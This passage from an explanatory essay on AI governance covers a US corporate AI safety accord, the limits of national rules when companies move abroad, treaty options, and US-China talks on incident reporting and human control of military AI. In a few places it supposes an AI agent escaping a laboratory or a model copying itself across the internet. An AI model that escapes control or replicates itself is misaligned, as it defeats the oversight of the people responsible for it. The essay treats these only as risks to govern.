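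Each company promised four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings.

Officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, a month before their deadline of 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their internal controls. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

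The accord still has some value. Auditors will see more than the public does, and a director who receives a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. A company that publicly promised an audit and did not carry it out might also face a claim that it deceived its customers. But an auditor who finds a serious danger can only tell the company, which can carry on anyway. All four layers depend on people the company employs, hires or appoints.

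### Can a company escape by moving?

National rules are weaker if the people they restrain can move abroad, and Wilson warns that governments may not regulate at all if they fear losing an industry to a rival.

The problem is more serious when the regulated activity is easy to move. A biologist with a few freezers could relocate within months. A company with $50 billion of data centres could not move them that quickly, but it could build the next one elsewhere or rent computers abroad. Economists generally find that some factories move to escape pollution rules, but that wages, transport and access to customers often matter more. Most companies will probably stay and obey a safety rule if it costs a small part of what they earn.

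A country can also set conditions for selling to its residents. Suppose a foreign company earns a profit of $1.5 billion a year in that country. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would be well worth taking to keep that market, but the company would leave if compliance cost more than $1.5 billion a year.

A rule about sales can protect a country's own consumers from a flawed product, but not from a virus or an AI agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its next AI models that handle images as well as text in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable, but it continued to develop them. Losing market access also would not deter an army or a terrorist group that has nothing to sell.

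### A treaty, or an agreement among a few states

Wilson prefers one new treaty for all three technologies, partly because they may merge. He gives the example of a weapon that would release an engineered organism when a nanoparticle detected certain genes. The treaty could belong to the United Nations or be linked to the World Health Organization (WHO). He thinks amending existing treaties would be worse because states wrote them for other purposes and would have to change them substantially.

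Recent experience with treaties is discouraging. WHO members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, and they left the difficult terms for sharing dangerous germs and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO. Amending the Biological Weapons Convention would at least build on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, but an amendment would bind only the states that accept it and would not cover AI.

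A few leading states can move faster if they control something everyone else needs. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries that exported nuclear equipment, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on common conditions for selling it. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. A similar group would suit DNA synthesis or advanced chips well. But countries outside it would resent rules they had no part in making, as many have resented the nuclear group, and some would try to make the equipment themselves.

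The United States and China are the two states that matter most for AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

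The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement, which the White House put in writing, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

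These talks are not regulation, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The restriction shows that a government that controls a vital supply can restrict work that has moved abroad. But China may be less willing to share what it knows about AI accidents with a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry.

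An incident channel requires much less of either government than a common rule would. Both have reason to want a warning about a model that is copying itself across the internet, whoever built it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion at least ten days after discovering it, and a model that was still spreading could do a great deal of damage in that time.
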